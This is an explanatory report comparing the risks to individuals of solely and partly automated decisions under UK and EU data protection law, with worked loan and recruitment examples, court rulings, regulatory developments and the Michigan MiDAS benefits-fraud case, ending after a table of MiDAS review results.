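# Solely automated and partly automated AI decisions: comparing the risks to individuals

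## What solely automated and partly automated decisions are

A solely automated decision, also called a fully automated decision, is one that a computer system makes about a person with no meaningful human involvement before it takes effect. In a partly automated decision, an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives a score or recommendation and a person meaningfully decides each case. Many organisations call this decision support. Banks, employers and public bodies use both kinds to decide who gets credit, a job interview or a benefit. These are significant decisions, meaning that they have a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. It is not obvious which kind exposes people to more risk, because someone who checks a system's output can remove its mistakes, miss them or add new ones.

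Suppose an applicant asks a lender for £4,000 through its website. She enters her income, rent and debts, and a statistical model estimates the chance that she will repay. In one version, the lender's software compares the estimate with a cut-off and shows her a refusal a few seconds later, without anyone at the lender seeing her application. In the other version, the same estimate goes to a loan officer along with her bank statements. The officer sees that she missed two payments in a month when her wages came late, rings her to check, and approves the loan.

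Both versions use the same software and differ only in what happens between the estimate and the decision, so nobody can tell from the model alone which kind of decision it feeds. The system doesn't have to be sophisticated either. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), points out that a small set of if-then rules for eligibility would probably not count as AI, but the results can still be automated decisions in the legal sense. If the loan officer had accepted every estimate without opening the file, the second version would have been solely automated too. Human involvement is meaningful when someone with the authority, competence and information to change a decision actively reviews the case before the decision takes effect, though the legal test has further details.

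### The law and the regulator

Most of this vocabulary comes from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on how organisations may use information about people, and the United Kingdom has its own version, the UK GDPR. Both apply to personal data, which is information about an identifiable person, whether or not it includes a name. For example, the ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection* treats a customer's pattern of purchases as personal data if it is unlike anybody else's, because it can single that customer out.

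Before an organisation starts high-risk processing of personal data, the GDPR requires it to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which sets out the risks to people. Solely automated systems that make significant decisions always need one, as ICO staff members Binns and Gallo explained in *Fully automated decision making AI systems* (2019). They also recommended using the DPIA to ask whether full automation is appropriate.

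The ICO publishes guidance on these laws, investigates complaints and takes enforcement action. On 30 September 2026 a new body, the Information Commission, took over its role and powers, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, a release from the government's digital and culture department (DCMS). The new body still uses the initials ICO.

### The range between the two

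Real systems often fall somewhere between the two loan stories. Six arrangements cover most of the ground.

| Arrangement | What happens to a loan application | Whose case a person sees before the decision takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic decision | Software approves or refuses | Nobody's |
| Automatic decision, review on request | Software approves or refuses; an applicant can ask a member of staff to look again | Nobody's |
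| Automatic approval, human review of refusals | Software approves strong applications; an officer decides the rest | Everyone the system would refuse |
| Human review of uncertain cases only | Software settles the clear cases both ways; an officer decides the middle | Those near the cut-off |
| Human decision on every case, with AI advice | An officer decides with the score in view | Everyone's |
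| Human decision without AI | An officer decides from the file | Everyone's |

UK law gives people the right to obtain human intervention in a significant decision that is solely automated, so an organisation making such decisions must generally be able to provide it. Automated decisions without this provision are for smaller matters, such as which product a shopper sees on a website.

In the third arrangement, a person reviews only the applicants who stand to lose. Some employers do the reverse. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals said that they automated rejections entirely. In a clear example of the fifth row on the same ICO page, a tool ranks candidates on their interview answers. A recruiter then reviews all the scores and answers, looks at CVs and other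 material not covered by the tool's ranking, and decides whether each candidate goes forward.

The fourth arrangement requires the lender to have some measure of uncertainty. Many statistical models can produce a confidence score with each output, and the ICO advises that reviewers should have more input when the score is lower. In both this arrangement and the third, a single system makes solely automated decisions about some applicants and supports partly automated decisions about others, so an organisation has to classify the decisions people receive rather than the system as a whole.

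The last row is there because organisations often already make decisions this way. Officers working from paper files make mistakes too, and an organisation that leaves this option out has no baseline for comparing the others.

### Taking part in a decision and being able to correct it

It also matters what happens if the person does nothing, which a count of the cases they see leaves out. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and a switch if it produces decisions by default and the person can only prevent, modify or override them. The loan officer who decides every case is a gate, because an application he never opens stays undecided. A manager who watches approvals on a screen and can halt them is a switch, because lending continues when she is away.

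Older classifications can hide this break. The levels-of-automation scale ranks arrangements by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer acts only if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts unless vetoed. The scale treats this as one step among several, but Baum and Laux argue that the human role changes in kind. When officers fall behind, applications queue at level 5, whereas at level 6 the computer sends out refusals that no officer has read.

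Switches also differ in timing. Some supervisors can step in before a decision takes effect, and Baum and Laux count among these cases a lender that holds back a day's decisions until someone has checked the batch. Others read the logs every week, which affects only how the system treats later applicants. An organisation can also set limits in advance, for example by barring the software from lending more than £10,000, and revise them as results come in. Review on request does not fit neatly into this scheme. It is corrective, because the refusal stands unless somebody acts, but it changes one person's outcome after the decision has taken effect, and the applicant must act first.

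A person can be a gate without contributing anything. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it becomes, whereas the ICO warns that rubber-stamping by a human does not exempt a decision from the rules on solely automated decisions. The two positions are compatible because Baum and Laux describe who causes what, while the ICO asks how good the review was. The ICO's distinction between solely and partly automated decisions depends on both causation and the quality of review. A partly automated system must have meaningful human involvement in every decision, while a solely automated system needs human intervention only case by case, to protect the rights of individuals who request it.

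Even two conscientious officers in the same position may use a score differently. One reads the file and forms a view before looking at the score, while the other interprets the file through the score. Baum and Laux treat this difference separately from the question of gates and switches because a person's value as an independent check often depends on whether they form their own view first.

### What "risk to individuals" covers

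In this report, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be for the affected person, meaning the person the decision is about. It does not include the organisation's own exposure to fines or bad debts, and the organisation's incentives may not match that person's. The ICO notes in its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the effects of new guidance, that when automated decisions go wrong, individuals often suffer the delay, stress or unfair outcomes, while the organisation that runs the system does not.

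The most direct harm is a wrong outcome. A lender may refuse someone who would have repaid, or lend to someone who cannot afford it. Severity varies a great deal. In the ICO's welfare example, a fraud model flags a legitimate claimant by mistake, and their income is disrupted during an extended review. A refused car loan is usually easier to recover from, unless the person needs the car to get to work.

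Average accuracy can hide unfair treatment of groups. A system that is wrong in 5% of cases overall may be wrong far more often for one ethnic group or age band. Models that learn from past decisions can repeat the biases in them, and people can also build bias into the tools directly. When the ICO audited AI recruitment tools, it found that some let recruiters filter out candidates based on protected characteristics and some inferred gender or ethnicity from names or application text.

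Loss of privacy is a third harm. The same audits found excessive collection and retention of personal data, including large pools of scraped data. Human review can add to the problem because, as the ICO acknowledges, a reviewer may need more personal data to confirm or reject an output. For example, our applicant's loan officer read her bank statements, which the software did not read.

Delay harms people even when the decision is right. A hardship payment helps much less if it is approved after the person has been evicted. People may also be unable to understand or contest a decision because they don't know a system was involved, receive no usable explanation, or can't find a clear way to reach a member of staff. The ICO considers that a system too complex to explain may also be too complex to contest or review. The difficulty is greater in public services because claimants cannot take their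 claims to a competitor.

Each of these harms can follow from either kind of decision, in different proportions.

### The ICO's position and where it comes from

Given that range of harms, neither kind of decision is likely to be riskier in general. The ICO states in its AI guidance that their relative risk "depends on the specific circumstances", and it tells each organisation to assess this in its own context.

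The law requires special safeguards for solely automated significant decisions that it does not require for decision support. The ICO describes this legal difference as applying regardless of the relative merits of the two, so it does not show that decision support is safer. An organisation that adds a reviewer in order to fall under the lighter rules has changed its legal position, but it still has to find out whether it has reduced the risk to applicants.

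The ICO insists that organisations distinguish between full automation and decision support from the beginning and document which one they intend. Senior managers should review and sign off the intended use, and should understand the main risks of each option well enough to challenge the proposal. For decision support, the organisation's risk management policies should also deal with automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without enough scrutiny. If an organisation does not know in advance which option will suit it, or believes that full automation would serve its purpose better but carry more risk to individuals, the ICO wants its policies and DPIA to cover the risks and controls of each option across the system's whole life.

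A reviewer who sees only the data the system has already used can add little. The organisation therefore has to decide at the design stage what else reviewers will look at and how they will get it, because access to more information is hard to add to a finished system.

The GDPR distinguishes solely automated decisions from others, and by 2019 the ICO had published guidance on human review. The AI guidance's treatment of the distinction originated in blog posts from that year, in which the ICO developed a framework for auditing AI. Reuben Binns, then the ICO's research fellow in AI, and Valeria Gallo, a technology policy adviser, wrote the first detailed post, *Automated Decision Making*. It already used the loan example, named the degree and quality of human review as the key factor, and listed automation bias and lack of interpretability as extra risks in complex systems. The law-firm blog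 Data Protection Report was sceptical at the time, concluding that many machine-learning systems might be unable to support the human involvement the ICO had in mind and would then count as solely automated whatever their owners intended.

The ICO turned this work into formal guidance in July 2020 and updated it on 15 March 2023, mainly to revise the material on fairness. It has marked the guidance as under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025. Article 22 of the UK GDPR had prohibited solely automated significant decisions except under specific conditions. The Act replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow these decisions more widely if the organisation provides safeguards, so the guidance's account of Article 22 is out of date. The guidance's view of relative risk did not depend on the old rule, and there is no sign that the ICO has abandoned that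 view.

The regulator published draft replacement guidance, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* gave that summer as the expected date for the final version, but a later report on online advertising, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the regulator's AI and automated decision-making guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

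### How common each kind is

The adoption figures in the ICO's draft impact assessment of March 2026 come from 2024 surveys. That year, 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, the share was 10%.

Finance is further along in its use of AI. According to a Bank of England survey that the ICO cites, 75% of UK financial firms used AI and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decision-making. The ICO puts the fully autonomous share of those automated uses at 2%, which would be about 1% of all AI applications in the sector (0.55 × 0.02). The 55% and the 2% can both be right only if the survey counted many arrangements in which a person still takes part as automated decision-making. The ICO's definition excludes those, so the 55% does not measure solely automated decisions.

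The surveys also predate February 2026, when most of the new Act's data protection reforms took effect. Solely automated decisions are now easier to adopt lawfully, so current figures are probably higher.

A harder problem is that organisations classify their own systems. The ICO observes that many call them decision support or "AI-enabled analytics", and it infers that solely automated decisions are rare because many systems keep some human involvement. That may be right, but an organisation's label for its system is weak evidence of what its reviewers do. In a government survey of organisations that had adopted AI, 84% said they checked automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. An organisation whose reviewers approve every recommendation after a glance would still be among the 84%. If much of this checking falls short of meaningful involvement,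 solely automated decisions are more common than the 1% figure suggests, and some organisations make them without knowing it.

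## Working out which kind of decision a system makes and which legal safeguards follow

An organisation can check how it has labelled a system by applying three tests to each outcome that a person receives. The person has received a solely automated significant decision if the outcome is a decision about them, the decision is significant, and nobody with the authority, training and information to change it reviewed the case before it took effect. In the UK, the safeguards in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR then apply. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of the draft guidance of 31 March 2026, sets out these tests and uses "ADM" (automated decision-making) only for decisions that meet all three.

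### Is there a decision about a person?

The UK GDPR does not define "decision". The ICO reads the word broadly, as a conclusion that follows consideration or analysis and may influence what happens to a person or engage their rights. A system's output counts as a decision only if the system evaluates personal information. A shop's payment system that rejects one type of card is applying a choice the shop already made, so the rejection is not the system's decision. A lettings platform that blocks a lease after weighing someone's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour has made a judgement about that person.

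Systems that apply fixed rules are difficult to classify. Some employers start their application forms with yes/no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and software removes anyone who gives the wrong answer. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, part of its recruitment study, this is not a decision in the legal sense because the software only enforces a static rule. That is hard to reconcile with the ICO's older view that a small set of if-then rules for eligibility can produce automated decisions.

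The two positions are probably compatible if the dividing line is whether the rules add up to an assessment. A rule that rejects every applicant without a driving licence does not assess them, but one that awards points for income, arrears and household size and refuses everyone below 60 does, even if an official chose every weight. The ICO takes a similar view of recruitment tools, classing their "fit" scores as profiling although recruiters set the weights. The statute does not settle this, so a court could draw the line elsewhere, and an organisation with a borderline rule is safer treating the results as decisions. An applicant who loses a job after misunderstanding a question about qualifications suffers the same harm whether or not the result counts as a decision, but if it does not, they have no right under these provisions to ask for human involvement.

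### Is the decision significant?

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal status or rights. The ICO's examples are decisions about visas, housing benefit, tax bills and fines. Other decisions are similarly significant if they have an equivalent impact on a person's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices, as refusing someone credit or a job does. A video service's film recommendations are solely automated decisions, but they rarely affect people enough to be similarly significant.

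Whether a decision is significant can depend on its context. In one of the ICO's examples, an online game profiles children as they play and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing. The ICO thinks these offers are likely to count as significant, although game features normally would not, because they manipulate the choices of people who are easily influenced. The same type of decision can also be significant for only some of the people it affects. For example, a bank that freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud may inconvenience one customer but leave another unable to pay rent. Unless the organisation is confident that it can accurately identify who is significantly affected, the ICO wants it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

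The ICO lists "approving or refusing" a public service, benefit or licence among decisions with a legal effect, so automatic approvals need the safeguards too, even where an officer decides every refusal. A person may have good reason to contest an approval if it gives them a smaller award than they were entitled to.

### Did someone review the case before the decision took effect?

Many processes that people think of as automated involve a person, so most disputes are about whether that person's involvement is enough. The ICO expects a reviewer to have the authority to change the result in time, to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and to take account of the data behind the decision. These expectations are not exhaustive, and reviewers have to meet them every time they make a decision about a person. The organisation should keep a record of how reviewers took part.

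Spot checks do not make all of a system's decisions partly automated, because a person reviews only some of them. If a lender has 10,000 applications and a person fully reviews one in 20 before the results are released, the other 9,500 applicants have received solely automated decisions. The checks may still be a good way to find faults in the system.

Entering data doesn't count as human involvement in a decision. A clerk who types an applicant's income and rent into a form works on the case before the decision, but has no say in the result the system produces from those figures. Designing the system doesn't count either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. An engineer who set a lender's cut-off last year cannot have considered that this year's applicant missed two payments because her wages came late.

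Human review that happens only on request comes too late to make a decision partly automated. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system decides on higher credit limits in real time and whose staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome.

Human involvement can be meaningful even when an automated system gathers the evidence. Suppose an employer's clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and the HR manager reviews the records and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, even though the manager would not have acted without the flag. By contrast, a pay decision is solely automated if an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets their pay for each shift without anyone reviewing the result.

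Profiling, which means using automated analysis to assess or predict things about a person, makes meaningful review harder. The ICO tells organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, because human reviewers often struggle to explain or challenge a complex profile. For example, a manager can check a report that an employee was late on six days against clock-in records, but may have nothing to check a reliability score of 41 against.

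### A recruitment process where the sift decides

In this example, a company receives 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles, a scale the ICO uses in one of its examples. The remaining numbers are invented. A question about the right to work removes 400 applicants. The other 9,600 take an online assessment, and a tool rates 5,600 of them red, 3,000 amber and 1,000 green. A hiring manager reads the answers of every green candidate and 500 of the amber ones, and picks 300 people for interview. She then scrolls through the names and ratings of the others and rejects them with a few clicks.

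The company believes that a manager decided every application, but the three questions give different answers for different candidates:

| Candidates | Number | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the right-to-work question | 400 | No decision, on the ICO's view |
| Manager read their answers | 1,500 | Partly automated, if she weighed the answers and felt free to depart from the rating |
| Red, rejected from the list | 5,600 | Solely automated |
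| Amber, answers never opened | 2,500 | Solely automated |

The 8,100 people rejected, 84% of those the tool rated, received solely automated decisions because the manager didn't consider the information behind the ratings, although she had the authority to change the outcomes and acted before they took effect. The ICO reaches the same conclusion in a case study that uses the same three colours. The manager in that case study had been trained to review every score but only glanced at the red candidates.

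Everyone the company interviewed or hired came from the 1,500, so if it reviewed only its successful candidates, it would find a careful human process. For most applicants, the sift was effectively the decision, and it came before the interviews that the company probably regards as its selection stage.

The ICO lets employers in this position either arrange meaningful human involvement in each decision about a candidate, or accept that the decisions are solely automated and provide the safeguards. Reading the other 8,100 applications at five minutes each would take one person 675 hours, or about 18 weeks of full-time work.

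### What the ICO found among employers

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* reports on evidence that over 30 employers voluntarily gave the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought they were using decision support, mainly because hiring managers looked at scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that many were likely making solely automated decisions.

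The employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Its earlier audits had found that many developers did not design or market their products to make decisions, but employers were using them that way anyway.

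Many employers did not realise they were making solely automated decisions, so they had not put the required safeguards in place, and their privacy notices did not properly explain the logic involved or the likely effects on candidates. However, the ICO found that many had ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, which it considers a good basis to build on.

The study cannot show how common the problem is. The ICO did not audit or investigate these employers, and the study gives no percentage. It examined processes, not outcomes, so it has no cases of harm to candidates. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than most, in which case the problem would be more common elsewhere. On the other hand, the ICO was interested in major employers and in tools for high-volume recruitment, where the temptation to skip files is greatest. A small firm with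 30 applicants has less reason to skip them.

### When a score is itself the decision

In the recruitment example, one company used the score and made the decision, but often one organisation calculates the score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with such a case in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. After a bank refused a woman a loan based on a poor score, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

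The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated individual decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judges were also worried that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision, but the agency would not have to provide it, and the bank could not because it did not have the details of the calculation.

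The Court set no threshold for what counts as drawing strongly on a score. If a bank follows a score in 95% of cases, its loan officers may be passive or the score may usually be right, so the rate of agreement alone doesn't settle the question. But the ruling means that a company in the EU can be making solely automated decisions even though staff at another company sign every refusal. A supplier that rates job candidates for many employers could be in the same position.

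In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

UK courts may take account of EU rulings made after 2020 but do not have to follow them. According to Mondaq, the ICO applies the rules to the organisation that uses a system's output to make a decision about someone, even if it bought the system from a supplier. A British lender in the position of SCHUFA's customer would therefore need to ask whether its own loan officer's review was meaningful.

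### The EU restriction and the UK permission

Under Article 22 of the EU GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to solely automated significant decisions. In SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice treated this right as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable protections, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

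The UK has moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", in the words of the ICO, quoted by the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy. The change, made by the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA), took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply retroactively, according to the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Decisions made before that date therefore remain subject to the old rules.

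A British lender no longer has to fit automatic refusals into one of the three exceptions. But Article 22C requires it to give applicants information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The information must be about the outcome in the applicant's own case, so repeating the privacy notice is not enough. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026) quotes the ICO as saying that people must be able to "meaningfully understand the decision".

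The lender also needs a lawful basis for using the data, as it would for any other processing. It cannot use "recognised legitimate interests", a new basis for pre-approved public-interest purposes that does not require organisations to weigh the effect on individuals. The ICO points out that the older "legitimate interests" basis, which does require that weighing, is separate and remains available.

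Special category data is subject to stricter rules in both systems. It includes information about health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. In the UK, an organisation can base a solely automated significant decision on such data, even partly, only if one of these conditions applies:

- the person has given explicit consent, and the decision rests entirely on that consent
- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, and a substantial public interest condition is met
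- the law requires or authorises the decision, and a substantial public interest condition is met

An organisation can fall under these conditions without asking anyone about their health. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, the ICO considers that inferred information may be special category data if an organisation uses it to infer or act on a sensitive characteristic, even when the inference is uncertain. That position concerns advertising, but the reasoning would extend to a benefits model that infers disability from spending patterns. The stricter rule applies only to solely automated decisions, so an organisation that relies on health data has a further legal reason to consider real human review.

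### Which of these rules may still change

The UK statute is settled, but the ICO's guidance on it is still in draft. The ICO's timetable of guidance in development, *Technology*, gives winter 2026 for the final version, later than the summer date law firms had reported. The previous guidance, written for the old Article 22, remains available, but the ICO plans to withdraw it once the new version is final. An organisation classifying its decisions now should start from the wording of Article 22A and use the draft as the best guide to how the regulator reads it.

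The duty to prepare the statutory code comes from regulations in force since 12 May 2026, Mondaq reports. Responses to a call for evidence on AI agents, open until 20 November, will help shape the code, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). Agents carry out tasks and use tools, often without a person approving each step. This makes it harder to establish when human review happens, since an agent may take several actions that affect someone before anyone reviews them.

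The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, its package to simplify digital regulation. The proposed text would list the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also let an organisation argue that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make the contract exception much easier to use, because necessity is otherwise hard to show when a loan officer could do the same job. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) opposes the change.

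The Council, which represents the member states, has so far been less keen. Its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) dates from 20 February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a leaked compromise appeared to remove the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council published its intended amendments in June. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position on the data protection part when the law firm NautaDutilh reviewed the package in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). After that, the three institutions would have to negotiate a final text. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

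### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also sets rules that apply whether or not a person makes the final decision. It classes some systems as high-risk, including many used for recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

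Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, although for some biometric identification systems two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For a credit model, a supervisor who can halt the system and reverse its refusals (a "switch" in Baum and Laux's terms) may be enough. A lender could therefore comply with Article 14 and still make solely automated decisions under the GDPR. It would need to satisfy both laws, because a person can oversee a system effectively without considering each applicant.

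The AI part of the Digital Omnibus has delayed the high-risk duties, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to NautaDutilh, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in areas such as recruitment and creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the change took effect on 27 July.

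### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers both systems that make administrative decisions about people and systems that only assist the officials who make them. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels. The levels range from I, where the likely effects are small, brief and reversible, to IV, where they are very serious and irreversible.

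At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must be involved at defined points and a human must make the final decision. Other duties, such as testing and explanation, also become more demanding at higher levels. The Treasury Board revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments until June 2026 to bring older systems into line.

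A system that renews fishing permits might score at level I, whereas one used to determine whether a family keeps its only income would probably score at level III or above, so an official would have to make the decision. The rule is simple to apply once the score is known, but it rests on the assumption that serious decisions are safer when a person makes them. The ICO does not assume this, and leaves organisations to find out whether it is true of their own systems.

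The four sets of rules treat the two kinds of decision as follows.

| Rules | When a system may make a significant decision alone | Decisions that a person meaningfully makes with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Contract necessity, legal authorisation or explicit consent | Outside the article |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Generally, with safeguards; strict conditions for special category data | Outside the articles |
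| EU AI Act, Article 14 (high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest) | Not settled by the article; people must be able to override and stop the system | Covered |
| Canada's directive (federal departments) | Impact levels I and II | Covered |

### Whether the law rewards token review

A familiar objection to the GDPR's approach is that it gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process, since a decision escapes the special safeguards once a person is meaningfully involved, and it costs least to add someone who does very little.

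The recruitment example shows how strong the incentive for token review can be. Reading the 8,100 neglected applications properly would take 675 hours. If the company instead accepted that these rejections are solely automated and offered human intervention, and 3% of the rejected candidates asked for it, the reviews would take 81 hours at 20 minutes each. Scrolling past the names at 10 seconds each would take 22.5 hours. On these invented figures, token review takes the least time and proper review takes 30 times as long.

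Defenders of the rules reply that token review does not change a decision's legal status. If the reviewer did not really consider the case, the decision was still solely automated, and the organisation owes the affected person every safeguard it thought it had avoided. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). Parliament has also strengthened this argument by putting "meaningful human involvement" into the statute, as the phrase had previously appeared only in guidance.

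The reply is right about the law, but it depends on someone discovering that the review was token. A rejected candidate cannot see how long the manager spent on her application. If the employer believes a person made the decision, it won't send her the information that would prompt her to challenge it. Many employers in the ICO's study omitted the safeguards for this reason. According to Arnold & Porter, several either did not know or did not acknowledge that they were making solely automated decisions. The threat of a fine may discourage deliberate evasion, but it does little to correct an honest mistake. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* also highlighted organisations that claimed human review to escape the rules.

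The reply also leaves out people whose reviewer was conscientious but wrong. They had a real human decision, so Article 22C gives them no right to contest it. They keep their general data protection rights, such as access to their data and correction of errors, and in some areas they can appeal, as benefit claimants can to a tribunal. Canada's directive avoids this gap by requiring departments to explain decisions and tell people how to seek recourse, whether or not an official took part. Article 86 of the AI Act will similarly give people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, even when a person made them with AI advice.

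Extending the UK safeguards to all significant decisions would mean organisations could no longer avoid them through token human review, but it would also remove one reason to provide meaningful review. Canada addresses this by requiring humans to make the decisions at higher impact levels, which the UK does not do outside the special category rules. Under current UK law, the most practical protection is probably the record of human involvement that the ICO expects organisations to keep. An employer that logs which applications its managers opened before rejecting them can count its solely automated decisions, and a regulator can ask to see the log.

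## Identifying the risks of solely automated decisions

Once an organisation knows which of its decisions are solely automated, it can assess how they might harm people. Solely automated decisions differ from partly automated ones mainly in how far a single error can spread and who has to find it.

### One fault repeated in every case

Suppose a lender has 20 loan officers, each deciding 500 applications a year. One of them misunderstands the rule on part-time earnings and wrongly refuses everyone who relies on such earnings. If 10% of applicants do, she wrongly refuses 50 people a year, and a colleague who applies the rule correctly may notice. If a programmer builds the same misunderstanding into software that decides all 10,000 applications, the software wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Nobody else at the lender is deciding similar cases differently, so the refusals don't look odd.

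The applicants also lose a second chance. If an officer refuses someone by mistake, that person may get a different officer next time, but the software will refuse the same application every time. Other lenders that use the same supplier's product will probably refuse the application too.

### Unusual people and unexamined assumptions

A machine-learning system finds patterns in past cases, its training data, and applies them to new ones. Even an accurate system will sometimes misjudge an individual. The ICO warns that this can happen to an "outlier", someone whose circumstances differ substantially from those in the training data.

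Suppose the lender's model was trained mostly on data from people with monthly salaries. An applicant who works on a fishing boat receives most of his income in two payments a year, and the model may treat the months in between as unemployment. A loan officer could ask him about those months, but the software has no field for his answer. The model's confidence score may not reveal the problem either, because it can be high even for kinds of applicants who were rare in the training data.

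Errors can also come from choices that designers made before the system processed any applications. The ICO's example is a model that groups ages into bands, such as 20 to 39, and treats everyone in a band alike. If 8% of borrowers in their twenties and 4% of those in their thirties failed to repay, a band with equal numbers of each would have a rate of 6%. A lender that refuses any group above 5% would reject the whole band, although narrower bands would have let it accept the borrowers in their thirties. According to the ICO, the validity of such choices may be questioned only when an individual challenges a decision. A 35-year-old applicant who doesn't know the bands exist is unlikely to make that challenge.

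### The work left to the affected person

When nobody checks a decision before it takes effect, the affected person is usually the first who can catch a mistake. The right to human intervention helps only those who use it, and to use it they have to receive the notice, realise that the decision is wrong, work out why, find evidence and reply in time. Some errors arouse no suspicion. A claimant whose award is £20 a week too low still receives money and may never check the amount.

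Binns and Gallo point out that people may struggle to tell which variables to object to when a model uses hundreds of features in a non-linear way, so that the effect of one fact depends on others. A borrower who has never missed a payment can easily dispute a letter that says she missed three, but it is much harder for her to dispute a score that depends slightly on each of 300 facts about her.

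Binns and Gallo also expect more challenges when people don't understand how the system reached its decision. The number of challenges is therefore a poor measure of error. People may give up on challenging wrong decisions, or challenge correct ones because the system's letters are unclear.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Several of these problems occurred together in Michigan. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to identify fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits and to impose penalties on them. MiDAS cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024). The state hoped it would improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to an explainer from the University of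 Michigan's Ford School (2024).

Many accusations came from averaging wages. The agency had quarterly figures for what employers had paid each worker, but people claim unemployment benefits for particular weeks. It spread the wages evenly across the quarter and treated the result as evidence that the person had worked while claiming. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other nine, would appear to have hidden earnings of $400 in every week of her claim. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice.

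Even a real overpayment does not prove fraud, because people make honest mistakes. The system also decided whether an overpayment was fraud, and charged large penalties automatically. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a human check the computer's conclusions.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and then reviewed the old ones. The Associated Press (2017) reported the results of the first batch. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final totals for findings that people had not appealed.

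| Fraud findings under review | Cases | Share reversed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer decided alone, first batch | 22,427 | 93% | Associated Press |
| Computer decided alone, final total | 40,195 | 85% | Michigan Talent Investment Agency |
| Computer started the case, investigator took it further | 22,589 | 44% | Michigan Talent Investment Agency |

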